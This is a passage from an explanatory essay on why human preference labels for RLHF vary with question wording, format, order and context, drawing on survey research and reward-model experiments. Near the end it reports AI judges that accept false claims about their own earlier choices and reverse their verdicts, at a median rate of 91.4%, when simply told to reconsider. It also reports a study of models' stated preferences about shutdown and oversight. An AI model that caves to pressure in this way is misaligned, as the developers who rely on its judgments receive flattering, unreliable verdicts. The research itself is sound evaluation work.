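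The 57% share of non-attitudes applies only to these 44 cases, which were selected because the scores differed. It cannot be extended to annotators' answers in general, because the researchers do not report how many exact repeats received similar scores. They also assigned the types partly by content, and usually treated a large difference as a non-attitude if they could not imagine anyone having a preference about the exchange. All 18 cases with greetings, thanks and similar exchanges were classed as non-attitudes, but the method made this result likely.

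Context could also explain the scores for greetings. In PRISM, a person's opening prompt goes to up to four models, and the person scores their replies together. A plain greeting might deserve 100 beside a broken reply and 50 beside warmer ones. The person would then have a context-dependent preference, like Hsee's students who saw two candidates side by side, rather than no preference.

The paper's most consequential claim is that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. For this analysis, the researchers measured inconsistency differently. They divided the variance of an annotator's scores for different prompts on one theme, such as self-harm or privacy, by the variance of that annotator's scores for randomly chosen prompts. The more consistent annotators, whose ratios were below the median, gave harm scores 13.2 points higher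 on average than those above it, and the correlation between the ratio and the average score was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable judgments tend to be more permissive.

But a high ratio does not necessarily mean that an annotator is unstable, since nobody in this analysis answered the same question twice. The scale's upper limit could also produce the correlation. Suppose a strict annotator gives 100 to every prompt about self-harm and 0 to harmless prompts elsewhere. The scores within the theme do not vary, so the ratio is zero. A more lenient annotator who gives the same self-harm prompts 40, 60, 80 and 100, depending on how much dangerous detail each requests, has a higher ratio but has made finer distinctions between them.

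The published 18.6% also seems too high, because it appears to add two separate counts together. In simulated panels of five, the label flipped for 17 of PluriHarms's 150 prompts when only the more consistent half of the annotators voted, and for 11 when only the less consistent half did. Keeping only the more consistent half therefore changes about 11% of the labels. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether such filtering would produce a better reward model.

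### Choosing the same patient again

The kidney studies give a cleaner measure because the researchers planned the repeats. Participants choose which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney, a forced choice with the same form as a comparison label. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. The same six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their features in a new order. The analysis covers 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second, in which the six pairs appeared twice per session.

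Some of these pairs were easy. In one, the first patient would gain 20 years of life to the second's 10, had an elderly dependent, could return to work and was healthier in other ways. Participants gave their usual answer to such pairs about 99% of the time. Other pairs involved trade-offs. In one, the first patient would gain 25 years to the second's 20, but had waited less time and could work only 10 hours a week to the second's 30. On the three hard pairs in the second study, participants gave their usual answer 86% to 88% of the time. Boerstler and colleagues put the rate of changed answers on controversial pairs at 10–18%, though the averages in their tables run from about 10% to 14%.

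The best predictor of whether participants changed their answers was how similarly they valued the two patients. The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each participant's answers, and participants changed their minds more often when the model gave the two patients similar scores. Slips of the hand do not explain the changes, since participants in the second study had to confirm each choice and went back in fewer than 2% of cases. Haste does not explain them either, since on one hard pair the answers that departed from a person's usual choice took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for the others.

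The number of differences between the patients mattered much less. All three hard pairs differed in five features, but so did one of the easy pairs. The hard pairs were hard because some differences favored one patient and some favored the other. This is a problem for learning how a person weighs one feature against another, because answers to close calls are the most informative and also the least stable.

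In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with more people and eight features per patient. Across the six repeated pairs, 6% to 20% of answers departed from the participant's usual choice, and the rate was lowest for the pairs with the fewest trade-offs. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 completed at least three valid sessions and 132 completed all five. Those who stayed were probably more careful than those who dropped out, so answers in the whole group may have been less stable.

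This way of counting also makes people look more consistent than they are. If someone tosses a coin six times, the more common side will account for 66% of the tosses on average. A participant who chose at random on all six occasions would therefore seem to depart from a "usual choice" only 34% of the time, so 20% is a high rate.

Unstable participants were also harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues trained a small neural network on each participant's choices, using the Bradley–Terry formula. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for participants who were unstable in both their answers and their apparent decision rules than for those who were stable in both. The gap was 5 points for a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on all participants' choices. Part of this gap is unavoidable, since no model can predict a choice made at random. But in three of four tests, the errors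 for the unstable group also grew as participants answered more questions after the training session. Randomness alone would not cause this increase, so some of these participants were probably changing how they decided.

The more stable participants also changed, relying more and more on the feature that mattered most to them. This fits Plott's discovered preference hypothesis, but tired people also look at fewer features, and learning and fatigue cannot be told apart from choices alone. A developer would want to train on the later answers if participants were learning and on the earlier ones if they were getting tired.

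Estimates of how much people's decision rules change need a baseline. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each session and checked how often two models made the same prediction. In the second study, models from different sessions of the same person agreed 80% of the time, and models of different people agreed 73% of the time. When the researchers generated answers from a rule that never changed, the session models still agreed only 89% of the time, because 60 answers are too few to identify a rule precisely.

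### Why people change their answers

Political scientists have studied unstable answers for much longer than AI researchers have. Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, measured this instability in 53 surveys. Most of these surveys asked people to choose between two hypothetical candidates, each described by a list of attributes, and showed them the same pair again a few questions later. On average, 23.0% changed their answer. Instability also occurs outside online surveys. In a 1948 study, voters reported their choice of candidate twice, a month apart, and Jenke and King estimate that between 11% and 33% changed their answer.

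Philip Converse offered the best-known explanation for why people change their answers in 1964. He argued that many people have no real opinion even on prominent political issues, but politely pick an option anyway, almost at random. Raw survey results can seem to fit this explanation. *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) reproduces panel data from 1980 in which only 45% to 55% of people gave the same answer six months later, compared with about 30% expected by chance.

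Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that people do have stable attitudes and that vague questions measure them badly. Researchers can test this by averaging each person's answers to several questions on the same issue. Suppose half the variance in answers comes from attitudes and half from noise, so that answers to the same question on two occasions correlate at 0.5. If the noise is independent across questions, averages of ten such answers will correlate at 0.91. If the answers contained nothing but noise, the average would be no more stable than a single answer. Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder reported in 2008 that averages are much more stable than single answers.

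This is strong evidence against the idea that most people have no opinions on politics. It does not rule out a sizeable minority who have none, because the rest of the population would still make the averages look stable. The evidence also concerns issues that people have heard about for years, and Converse's explanation may fit less familiar questions better, such as whether a chatbot's greeting deserves 60 or 80.

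Zaller and Feldman rejected both accounts. They argued that most people hold several conflicting considerations on an issue and answer from whichever come to mind. They cite a man whom the political scientist Jennifer Hochschild interviewed about guaranteed incomes. He thought the rich were mostly undeserving but was also angry at people who refused to work, and he couldn't decide which mattered more. He had opinions, but no single answer that a better question could have uncovered. The theory also explains why earlier questions affect answers to later ones. In a Cold War experiment, 37% of Americans said they would allow communist reporters into the United States, but 73% said so when first asked whether American reporters should be allowed into Russia. Of political scientists' explanations, this one is closest to Slovic's account of constructed preferences.

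Jenke and King argue that much of the instability is random, because people vary from moment to moment and would do so even with clear opinions and perfect questions. They rewrote four questions from a long-running American election survey to fix known faults, and none of the changes significantly reduced instability. People who spent two seconds on a question were no more consistent than if they had tossed a coin. Instability fell as people spent longer, but levelled off at about 22% after ten seconds. It was 21% among people who said that nothing had been preoccupying them before the survey, and 13 points higher among those who were very preoccupied.

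Jenke and King also told people what their preference should be. In one survey, they said there was a three in four chance that candidate A was better for the respondent and the country, gave no other information, and asked for a vote in each of four contests. Voting for A every time gives the best chance of being right, but 45% of people did something else. Across eight such experiments, an average of about half did. Many people seem to pick the likelier option about as often as it is likely to be right. This shows that people do not always choose the option they believe is better, though it doesn't quite show that they choose at random, since someone who splits four votes may be hedging on purpose.

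The instability might have arisen because the candidates were too similar. In Jenke and King's *Supplementary Appendix* (2026), instability was lower when the candidates had less in common, but it was still about 20% when they differed on all six attributes. Jenke and King infer that something other than near-indifference must contribute. The kidney studies cast doubt on that inference, because stability for pairs of patients that differed in five features was 99% in one case and 86% in another. Two candidates who differ in every respect can still be hard to choose between if each has some attributes the voter likes.

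Jenke and King also usually reversed the order of the candidates when they repeated the question. A respondent who always clicked on the left-hand candidate would count as having changed their answer whenever the order was reversed. The 23% probably includes randomness, close calls and habits like this, but the surveys do not show how much each contributes.

### What a single flip rate cannot tell you

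Even if the 23% were free of these complications, it would be compatible with very different populations. Suppose that a person gives their usual answer with probability p each time, independently. They give different answers on two occasions if they depart from their usual answer on exactly one of them, so the flip rate is

p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

This equals 23% when p is about 0.87. So the figure fits a population in which everyone has a preference and expresses it 87% of the time. But it fits equally well if 46% of people toss a coin, which makes them flip half the time, and the other 54% never change. Everyone in the first population has something to tell a developer, while nearly half of the second population contributes pure noise. (The kidney results are in the same range. If everyone gives their usual answer 86% of the time, 24% will change between any two occasions.)

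Asking a third time doesn't help identify why people change their answers if opinion is evenly split between the two options. Three answers to a two-way question either all agree or include one that differs from the other two. If one differs, two of the three possible pairs of answers disagree. The share of people with one differing answer must therefore be one and a half times the flip rate, or 34.5%, whatever the cause.

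A fourth asking does separate the two populations, as these percentages show:

| Pattern of four answers | Everyone gives their usual answer 87% of the time | 46% toss coins, the rest never change |
|---|---|---|
| All four the same | 56.6% | 59.8% |
| Three to one | 35.4% | 23.0% |
| Two to two | 7.9% | 17.3% |

A researcher who counted only the people who gave four matching answers would need about 2,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Counting the people who split two to two would take only about 80, because people who answer at random often split evenly and people with a definite preference rarely do.

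In their second study, Boerstler and colleagues asked each question up to 20 times, so they could measure how consistent each participant was. On each of the three hard pairs, between 15 and 23 of the roughly 50 participants never changed their answer. Another 20 to 25 changed occasionally but still gave their usual answer at least 80% of the time. Eight or nine gave it less than 70% of the time, about as consistent as if they had tossed a coin.

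People seem to range from complete certainty to something close to guessing. If everyone gave their usual answer 86% of the time, only about 5% would give the same answer all 20 times, or 22% all ten times, and the actual share was higher. If all the changes came from people answering at random, very few people would be in the middle group, but more were. Boerstler and colleagues' Bradley–Terry results suggest that the same person's certainty also varies from question to question.

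Most participants leaned clearly one way even on hard pairs, which is fairly good news for methods that treat choices as noisy readings of a score. But the participants were a small group of volunteers judging kidney patients, and no annotators in these studies compared the same two AI responses 20 times.

### Consistent answers to a slanted question

Annotators could repeat their answers often and still be influenced by framing. Jenke and King tested this with 1,037 people, who answered the candidate question twice. Both times, some respondents first saw a question suggesting that voters should prefer candidates of a certain age, race or gender, or with certain personal qualities. The age question changed the share choosing one of the candidates by 11.3 percentage points the first time, and the gender question changed it by 10.8 points the second time. None of the added questions significantly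 changed how often people switched answers.

The size of these effects is uncertain. Only two of the eight comparisons were statistically significant, and neither of the two questions had a clear effect on both occasions. But the formula for the flip rate shows why priming can change choices without affecting instability. If a prior question lowers someone's chance of picking candidate A from 60% to 40%, their usual answer changes from A to B, but the flip rate stays at 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48%.

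Lichtenstein and Slovic's gambling experiments illustrate the same problem. A student who always chose the likely win but always put a higher price on the long shot would show no response instability on either question, even though the two answers contradict each other. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that an annotator can also consistently take "helpful" to mean informative when the developer meant supportive.

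Asking annotators the same question twice, as Ghafouri and colleagues recommend for a small share of items, can identify people who are guessing and questions that are close calls. It cannot detect a bias that affects both answers in the same way, such as a habit of picking the first response, unless the developer swaps the order of the responses the second time. Some researchers have also secretly swapped the annotator's recorded choice.

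## What the annotation interface adds to the label

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether people notice when an interface presents the response they rejected as the one they chose. Fifty people recruited online each read 20 prompts with two AI responses side by side, taken from a public Anthropic dataset, and picked the better response. For ten of the prompts, a new page then showed a single response under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a written reason. On four of these ten pages, the response shown was the one the person had rejected.

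People objected to 18 of the 200 swaps and missed the other 91%, and 39 of the 50 people objected to none. Psychologists call this choice blindness. Johansson and colleagues first demonstrated it in 2005 with photographs of faces, where people noticed 13% of swaps as they happened. In Wu's study, one person had picked an answer that said Lucifer is called the morning star because of an association with Venus. The answer swapped in described Lucifer as a planet, and the person praised it as "specific and accurate".

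This does not mean that 91% of comparison labels are wrong. An ordinary annotation system stores the choice when the annotator clicks, and nobody swaps it afterwards. Wu argues that annotators who notice a swap but keep quiet produce the same corrupted training signal, but that would be true only if the swapped choice replaced the stored one. (Wu also trained reward models on labels flipped on purpose, which is a separate experiment.)

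The result also doesn't show that people had no preference. The page showed only one of the two responses, so people had to remember what they had just read. A swap counted as noticed only if the person wrote that this was not the response they had picked. Criticising the response was not enough. AI models sorted the written reasons, with manual checks. In 21% of cases the reason fitted the substitute, so the person was clearly defending the response they had rejected. In 34.5% it fitted the response they had picked, and in 35.5% it was too vague to fit either.

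The experiment is better evidence about explanations than about choices. A developer who collects written reasons can't assume that those reasons describe what led to the choice.

### Wording the question

Other features of the interface can affect the choice before the system stores it. Training methods assume a formula for how people choose, and researchers usually try to find one that fits people better. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, instead tried to use such effects to get people to choose the way the formula assumes.

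Participants first learned a driving game on a grid. In a simple version, each move costs one point, a coin earns one point and reaching the destination earns 50. Participants then saw pairs of short paths from the same starting square and picked one. There are two sensible ways to judge a path. One is to add up the points earned along it, which the researchers call partial return. The other is regret, the number of points lost by not driving perfectly:

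regret = best total from the start − (points earned on the path + best total from its end)

Suppose the destination is six moves away, so the best total is 50 − 6 = 44. Path A goes three moves away from the destination and picks up a coin, for a partial return of −2. Path B goes three moves towards it, for a partial return of −3. A has the higher partial return, but it ends nine moves from the destination, where the best remaining total is 41, so its regret is 44 − (−2 + 41) = 5. B ends three moves from the destination, where the best remaining total is 47, so its regret is 44 − (−3 + 47) = 0. Under the logistic formula, someone who judges by partial return picks A 73% of the time, and someone who judges by regret picks it less than 1% of the time.

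In the first experiment, 39 people saw each path's partial return, 43 saw its regret, and 42 saw neither. Nobody told the first two groups to use the numbers, but their labels fitted the measure they saw significantly better than the control group's labels did. This shows that people can be influenced, but displaying these measures isn't a practical method, because a developer who could display the true reward wouldn't need human labels.

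In the second experiment, each group of ten people learned to calculate one of the measures and practised with feedback. Both groups' labels moved significantly towards the measure they had learned. When other participants had the same training but then labelled paths in a different game, the effect carried over for partial return but not for regret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, since regret is harder to calculate and people in the regret group reported more trouble focusing.

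The third experiment changed only the question, with nine people in each group. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" A second group answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", which was meant to encourage judging by partial return. A third answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?", which was meant to encourage judging by regret. The effect was small, and only the shift towards partial return was statistically significant (p < 0.05). Even that result is fragile, because the test treats each label as an independent observation, although only nine people supplied all the labels in each group.

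A follow-up with ten people per group added tunnels that moved the vehicle to a random place, so a good decision could have a bad outcome. The researchers asked one group "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping that people would also consider where the vehicle ended up. The labels did not move significantly towards the measure that includes this end position, but they did move significantly towards regret. A new wording may therefore change the labels in a way its author did not intend.

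Labels that fit the assumed formula better usually, but not always, led to a better learned reward function. People trained to judge by partial return followed that rule closely, but the reward functions learned from their labels did worse than those learned from the control group's labels.

These experiments show that an interface can steer how people express a value. They can't show that people construct the value while answering, because the experimenters had taught everyone what each move was worth. A participant could correctly prefer path A for its immediate outcomes and path B for its decision-making, without changing their mind about either. In the road-safety study, by contrast, nobody told participants how much money a life was worth.

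An annotator judging two chatbot replies has no table of points to consult. If new wording in the interface changes the label, the annotator may be reporting a different aspect of the same opinion or may have formed a different one, and we can't tell which from the label. The difference between partial return and regret also matters less for chatbots. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that it largely disappears when people judge a single response but becomes important again when they judge a long series of actions.

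### Scoring responses or comparing them

Instead of asking which response is better, a developer can ask for a score for each and take the higher one. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, made an early comparison of the two formats. Annotators scored single responses from 1 to 7, and annotators also compared pairs of the same responses, with "equal" as a permitted answer. The two formats gave different results for 59.4% of 500 pairs, as this breakdown shows:

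| | Compared: equal | Compared: A better | Compared: B better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| A scored higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| B scored higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

Most of the mismatch comes from ties. In 45% of pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. This is expected, because a seven-point scale can't record a slight preference between two responses that both deserve a 5. The formats produced opposite winners in 14.2% of pairs, or about a third of the pairs where both produced a winner.

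Annotators also disagreed with one another when they used the same format, so the 59.4% does not measure the effect of the format alone. Bansal and colleagues checked one annotator's comparisons against the majority verdict of three others, giving half a point when only one side answered "equal", and found 62.7% agreement. Applying the same rule to the table gives 63.1% agreement between scores and comparisons. By this rough check, changing the format caused about as much disagreement as changing the annotator. The format may still have some effect of its own, because a majority verdict is steadier than one person's answer.

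The format also mattered when people evaluated trained systems. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on an AI model's scores and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 responses. When people compared the chosen responses with those of a reference model, the comparison-trained reward model raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the score-trained one by 5.3. When people scored the responses instead, the comparison-trained model's gain was 4.3 points and the score-trained model's was 5. Bansal and colleagues conclude that each format favours systems trained with it. But the gains differed by only 0.7 points under scoring, so the explanation may simply be that scoring is less sensitive than comparison.

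It is unclear what people do differently when they score responses and when they compare them. The paper's abstract mentions a case in which annotators scored denser responses higher but preferred accuracy when comparing. In the example discussed in the text, however, the annotators who compared responses liked the denser one, and those who scored them marked it down.

Asking the same judge both to score responses and to compare them removes differences between judges, and this is easy to do with AI judges. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested thirteen models this way. The six responses to each question came from models of very different ability in an easy set, and from a single model in a hard set. GPT-5-Chat was the most consistent judge, but its scores matched its comparisons for only 77.7% of easy pairs and 41.5% of hard ones.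 Gemini 2.5 Pro's matched for 68.5% and 32.5%. Because judges could also declare a tie, random verdicts would match about a third of the time. The hard pairs are more like those in reinforcement learning, where one model generates all the responses. These judges are more than a year old, and newer ones may be more consistent.

### Order, scale and speech

Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, tested several features of the interface at once. They took 100 prompts from PRISM, each with two responses, and had 94 people either read the responses or hear a synthetic voice speak them. Each person rated 20 pairs on a slider from 1 to 100 with the numbers hidden, then named a winner or a tie. The responses were presented one after the other, and the researchers varied the order.

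People scored the second response about 2.6 points higher than the first, whether they read or listened. That could decide a close comparison but would rarely change a clear preference, since the median gap between the two scores was 34 points when readers named a winner. The usual side-by-side layout may have a different order effect because people can look back and forth. Randomising the order stops the order effect from favouring either response on average, but individual labels still depend on which response came first.

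The same slider gap meant different things in the two groups. When listeners named a winner, their median gap was 20 points, compared with 34 for readers. A developer who turned scores into comparison labels and treated any gap below 25 points as a tie would discard more than half of the listeners' stated preferences but fewer than half of the readers'.

In a follow-up on 30 of the prompts, a more expressive voice reduced the difference between listeners' and readers' gaps by about 61% on a standardised scale. Expressiveness may not be the whole explanation, because that voice also had a different speaking rate and came from different software.

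Readers and listeners gave the higher average score to the same response for only 53 of the 100 prompts, which is close to chance. But with about nine raters per response in each group, they would sometimes disagree even if the format had no effect. If two groups' average preferences correlate at r and follow a normal distribution, the chance that they favour the same response is

1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

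Broukhim and colleagues put the reliability of the average scores at 0.81 for listeners and 0.74 for readers. If the format made no difference, the correlation between the two groups' scores would be the square root of 0.81 × 0.74, or about 0.77, and the groups would agree on 78% of prompts. The expected agreement is probably lower, because the reliability figures cover all 200 responses, and it is easier to tell a good answer to one prompt from a poor answer to another than to separate two answers to the same prompt.

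A statistical model of the individual ratings gives firmer evidence. Listening did not favour either response overall, but the model fit significantly better when the effect of listening could vary from prompt to prompt. The favourite changed between reading and listening for 68% of the prompts that made sense only with the earlier conversation, and for 35% of the others. Both readers and listeners scored longer responses higher, but the effect was about 40% larger for readers, perhaps because listeners can't see at a glance how long a response is.

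Developers of speech models often convert text datasets to audio and keep the labels. These results suggest that many of those labels would have been different if the annotators had heard the responses instead of reading them. For a model that will speak to its users, it makes more sense to collect labels from people who have listened to the responses, though the results don't show which labels are right.

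### Knowing that the answers train an AI

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other either accepts the split or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, had people respond to proposals from other people or an AI, and told some of them that their choices would be used to train an AI. According to the WashU news story *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, each of the five experiments had roughly 200 to 300 participants, playing for $1 to $6. Those who thought they were training an AI were consistently more likely to reject unfair splits, even when it cost them money. They kept doing so after learning that their choices were no longer used for training.

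Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, distinguish two reasons people might do this: an intuitive response to social norms and a deliberate attempt at personal gain. A player who rejects a low offer may think that an AI ought to be fair, or may hope for better offers from it later.

These experiments did not study comparison labels, and annotators have no money at stake in their choices. But annotators usually know that their answers will train or test an AI. Because this part of the frame rarely varies, a developer can't find its effect by looking at the labels.

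Knowing that a label will help train an AI can change which reply a person chooses. Someone might enjoy a flattering reply but choose a franker one because they think an AI should be frank. Their label is misleading if the aim is to predict what they enjoy, but for learning how they think an AI should behave, it may be better than a label from someone who didn't know its purpose.

### AI judges have an interface too

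Developers who replace annotators with AI judges still have to write a question and put the responses in some order. When Feng and colleagues swapped the order, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave inconsistent verdicts on 7.2% of easy pairs and 25.0% of hard ones, and GPT-5-Chat did so on 14.3% and 43.6%. Some of this inconsistency is random variation, since the judges ran at settings that allow different answers to identical questions.

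Feng and colleagues also report figures for 20 graduate students, 14.5% on easy pairs and 33.2% on hard ones. But different students judged the two orders, so these figures include ordinary disagreement between people and don't measure how often one person changes their mind.

A judge may be inconsistent because it applies different criteria to different pairs of answers to the same question. To test this, Feng and colleagues had a judge write its criteria once for each question and apply them to every pair. Inconsistency between the two orders fell by 16.1%, so shifting criteria seem to explain only some of the problem.

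A more consistent judge is not necessarily more accurate. Feng and colleagues found that judges with more inconsistent verdicts also made more errors on questions with known answers, with a correlation of 0.89. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) had AI judges compare texts that people had already rated, and found that inconsistency was concentrated in close pairs and did not track how well a judge ranked the texts overall. Gemma-3-4B's verdicts were far more often circular than GPT-5.4-nano's, but its match to the human ranking was not significantly worse. Both findings can be true because mistakes on close pairs can make individual labels wrong while leaving a ranking built from many comparisons largely intact.

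Wu tested whether fifteen AI judges would notice a false claim about which response they had chosen. Each judge picked one of two responses and gave its reasons, and a follow-up message then calmly thanked it for preferring the other one. Nine judges accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, while the other six accepted it 4.1% to 33.0% of the time. The test measured reading more than memory, because each judge's earlier answer was still in the conversation.

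In another condition, the first answer contained only the choice, without reasons. Four of the fifteen judges then accepted the false account significantly more often, and DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six still noticed it nearly every time. The rise from near zero to over 50% mentioned in Wu's abstract is therefore not typical of the judges.

The judges were much easier to influence when the message described their choice correctly but disagreed with it. The thirteen judges with usable results switched at a median rate of 91.4% when told that the other response was much better and that they should reconsider. This is a serious weakness if a judge sees someone else's opinion before its final verdict, but it matters less in the usual arrangement, where the judge gives one verdict and nobody replies.

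Wu also reports that judges with "weak" preferences accepted the false account more often. But Wu counted a preference as weak if it disagreed with the dataset's human label, however confident the judge was. The finding may therefore reflect the judges' mistakes more than comparisons the judges found close.

Questions about what AI models themselves prefer depend on the format too. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, asked eight models about 15 outcomes, such as shutdown, loss of memory between conversations and human oversight. There were five formats:

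- choosing between two outcomes
- predicting one's own choice between them
- stating how much of one outcome is worth how much of another
- collecting points while a numbered cost rises, until the model stops
- doing the same with a cost described in words

Hung repeated each question five times and estimated how much of the variation came from each source. If a model's preferences belong to the model, it should differ from other models in the same way in every format. The variance of such stable differences was 0.028, while the variance of differences that changed with the format was 0.196. The format-dependent share is therefore

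0.196 / (0.196 + 0.028) = 87.6%

In simulated data with no format effect, this share averaged 27.8% and never exceeded 44.2%. Similar formats gave similar results, with correlations of 0.99 between choices and predicted choices and 0.86 between the two kinds of rising cost. But choices correlated at only 0.01 with the numbered costs and −0.29 with the verbal ones.

The 87.6% is a share of the differences between models, not of their answers as a whole. It also comes from only five models, because the data for Claude, Llama and Hermes had too many gaps. Hung acknowledges that a reversed scale in the verbal format could have produced the negative correlation. Human oversight was the only outcome on which differences between models were largely consistent across formats. Hung estimates that a reliable profile across all 15 outcomes would take about 38 formats.

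These questions concern a model's own situation, so the percentage does not apply to an AI judge comparing two essays. But the study's design is useful for annotation research. Earlier studies of AI preferences had differed in their models, outcomes and formats and reached conflicting conclusions, whereas this one changed only the format. A developer could do the same with annotators by showing them the same pairs of responses in several formats.

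### Annotation as a survey

If the way of asking affects the answers, people need to know how the developer asked to interpret the answers. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, argue that RLHF is partly survey research, because it elicits, filters and combines people's judgments. They find that it falls short of established survey standards, such as defining the population the answers should represent and checking that a question measures what it is meant to. They also examined OpenAI's technical reports, system cards and product documentation since 2017, and conclude that current disclosure is not enough to meaningfully assess whose values the models reflect.

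Developers aren't always trying to find out what people think. They often tell annotators in advance how to recognise a good response, much as a social media company gives its moderators rules. An annotator who sets aside a personal taste to follow those rules is doing the job correctly. D'Alonzo and colleagues accept this description, and treat RLHF as content moderation as well as a survey. This strengthens the case for disclosure, because outsiders can't know what the labels mean without seeing the rules annotators applied, or the question they were asked if they gave their own opinions.

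Even a company that keeps its labels private could publish the instructions, the exact question, the permitted answers and the way it selected annotators. Other researchers could then repeat the task with a different wording or layout. Such details matter in the comparison of scores and rankings, where Bansal and colleagues let annotators answer "equal" and published those answers separately. Readers can therefore see that most of the 59.4% mismatch came from ties, which they could not have seen in a dataset that records only a chosen and a rejected response.

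## What a reward model learns from labels that depend on the question

If a developer turns scores into comparison labels and adds them to labels from direct choices, the reward model gets no information about which question the annotator answered. This does little harm if the question only makes answers less reliable, but it can do a lot of harm if the question biases answers towards one of the responses.

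### Random errors and frame effects

Suppose annotators prefer A to B 70% of the time, but they click the wrong button for 15% of labels, whichever response they meant to pick. A's share of the labels is then

0.70 × 0.85 + 0.30 × 0.15 = 0.64

The reward gap, which equals the log odds, shrinks from 0.85 to 0.58 but still favours A. More generally, if p is how often annotators prefer A and e is the error rate, A's share of the labels is

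1/2 + (1 − 2e)(p − 1/2)

Errors like these move the share towards 50%, but they can't move it past 50% unless more than half of the labels are wrong. A developer who knows e can also reverse the calculation to recover p.

Now suppose nobody misclicks, but the labels come from two ways of asking. A wins 70% of the time when annotators choose directly and 35% of the time when they rate each response separately. (These figures are invented, but Lichtenstein and Slovic's students differed even more between choosing and pricing.) If w is the share of labels that come from direct choices, A's share of all the labels is

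0.70w + 0.35(1 − w)

Training then multiplies the odds of A over B by exp(gap/β), where β is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, use this relation directly as a training objective, by fitting the change in log odds to the difference in scores. With β = 0.1, the mix of questions has these effects:

| Labels from direct choices | Labels favouring A | Reward gap | Odds of A over B multiplied by |
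|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | 0.85 | about 4,800 |
| 80% | 63% | 0.53 | about 200 |
| 50% | 52.5% | 0.10 | about 2.7 |
| 20% | 42% | −0.32 | about 0.04 |
| 0% | 35% | −0.62 | about 0.002 |

The annotators answer each question the same way throughout the table. Only the number of labels from each question changes, yet the trained model goes from strongly favouring A to strongly favouring B. The gap changes sign when direct choices make up about 43% of the labels. A developer who bought an extra batch of ratings because they were cheap could reverse the model's preference without realising it.

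Collecting more labels in the same proportions doesn't help. With 20% direct choices, A's expected share is 42%. A sample of 100 labels has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so A could still get a majority by chance. With 10,000 labels the standard error is half a point, so the developer can estimate the share precisely, but it still depends on the mix of questions. Correcting for noise makes the problem worse, because a developer who wrongly assumed that 15% of these labels were random errors would adjust A's share from 42% to 39%, further from an even split.

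How often this happens in real training data is unknown. Ordinary disagreement between annotators could explain many of the cases where Bansal and colleagues' two formats produced opposite winners.

### Reward models trained on flipped labels

Wu measured how wrong labels affect a reward model by randomly flipping 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels in the training data, about 160,000 pairs from Anthropic's public dataset. The two reward models had 86 million and 2 billion parameters, and Wu tested them on 8,552 pairs with their original labels.

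The reward margin is the average amount by which the chosen response outscores the rejected one. In a curve fitted to the results, it halved when 16.3% of labels were flipped for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger one. Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the chosen response scores higher, changed little at first. For the smaller model, it dropped by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped and by 4.5 points with 30%, and fell to chance with 50%.

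Wu treats this as a warning that standard tests miss corrupted labels. But the formula for random errors predicts roughly this result, since such errors shrink gaps without changing which response is ahead, and accuracy depends only on that order. Halving every gap has the same effect on the optimised model as doubling β, so a developer could compensate by lowering β. The match with the formula is loose, however, because a reward model that reproduced the label frequencies exactly would lose at least half of every gap by the time 25% of labels were flipped, and the larger model lost half only at about 33%.

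Accuracy can also stay the same when a model's rankings change, because new errors can offset corrected ones. With 10% of training labels flipped, the smaller model and its counterpart trained on uncorrupted labels gave the higher score to different responses in 11% of test pairs.

Wu also ran a test closer to a frame effect, flipping the labels on either the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins or the 30% with the largest. Flipping the close pairs nearly eliminated the signal in both models, while flipping the clear pairs left most of it intact. The smaller model changed its preference on 40% of test pairs after the close pairs were flipped and on 23% after the clear pairs were flipped, compared with 20% when the same number of labels were flipped at random. Every label in the targeted group was wrong, so correct labels on similar pairs could not offset the errors.

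This result matters because the kidney studies also found the least stable answers on close pairs, where framing is most likely to decide the outcome. It is a little surprising that reversing the clearest preferences did so much less damage. Both models are small by current standards and learned from the same dataset, so the experiment is worth repeating.

Finally, Wu tested whether the smaller scores still served their practical purpose by having reward models pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. A reward model trained on the original labels then judged the picks. The benefit of picking shrank as more labels were flipped. At 50% it was effectively zero, which was inevitable because flipping half the labels at random leaves no information about which response was better. More worryingly, a developer would see even the reward model trained on pure noise give its picks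 higher and higher scores as the number of candidates grew, because the highest of 64 scores is usually higher than the highest of eight. That model's scores also weren't random, since they had a rank correlation of 0.39 with the length of the response.

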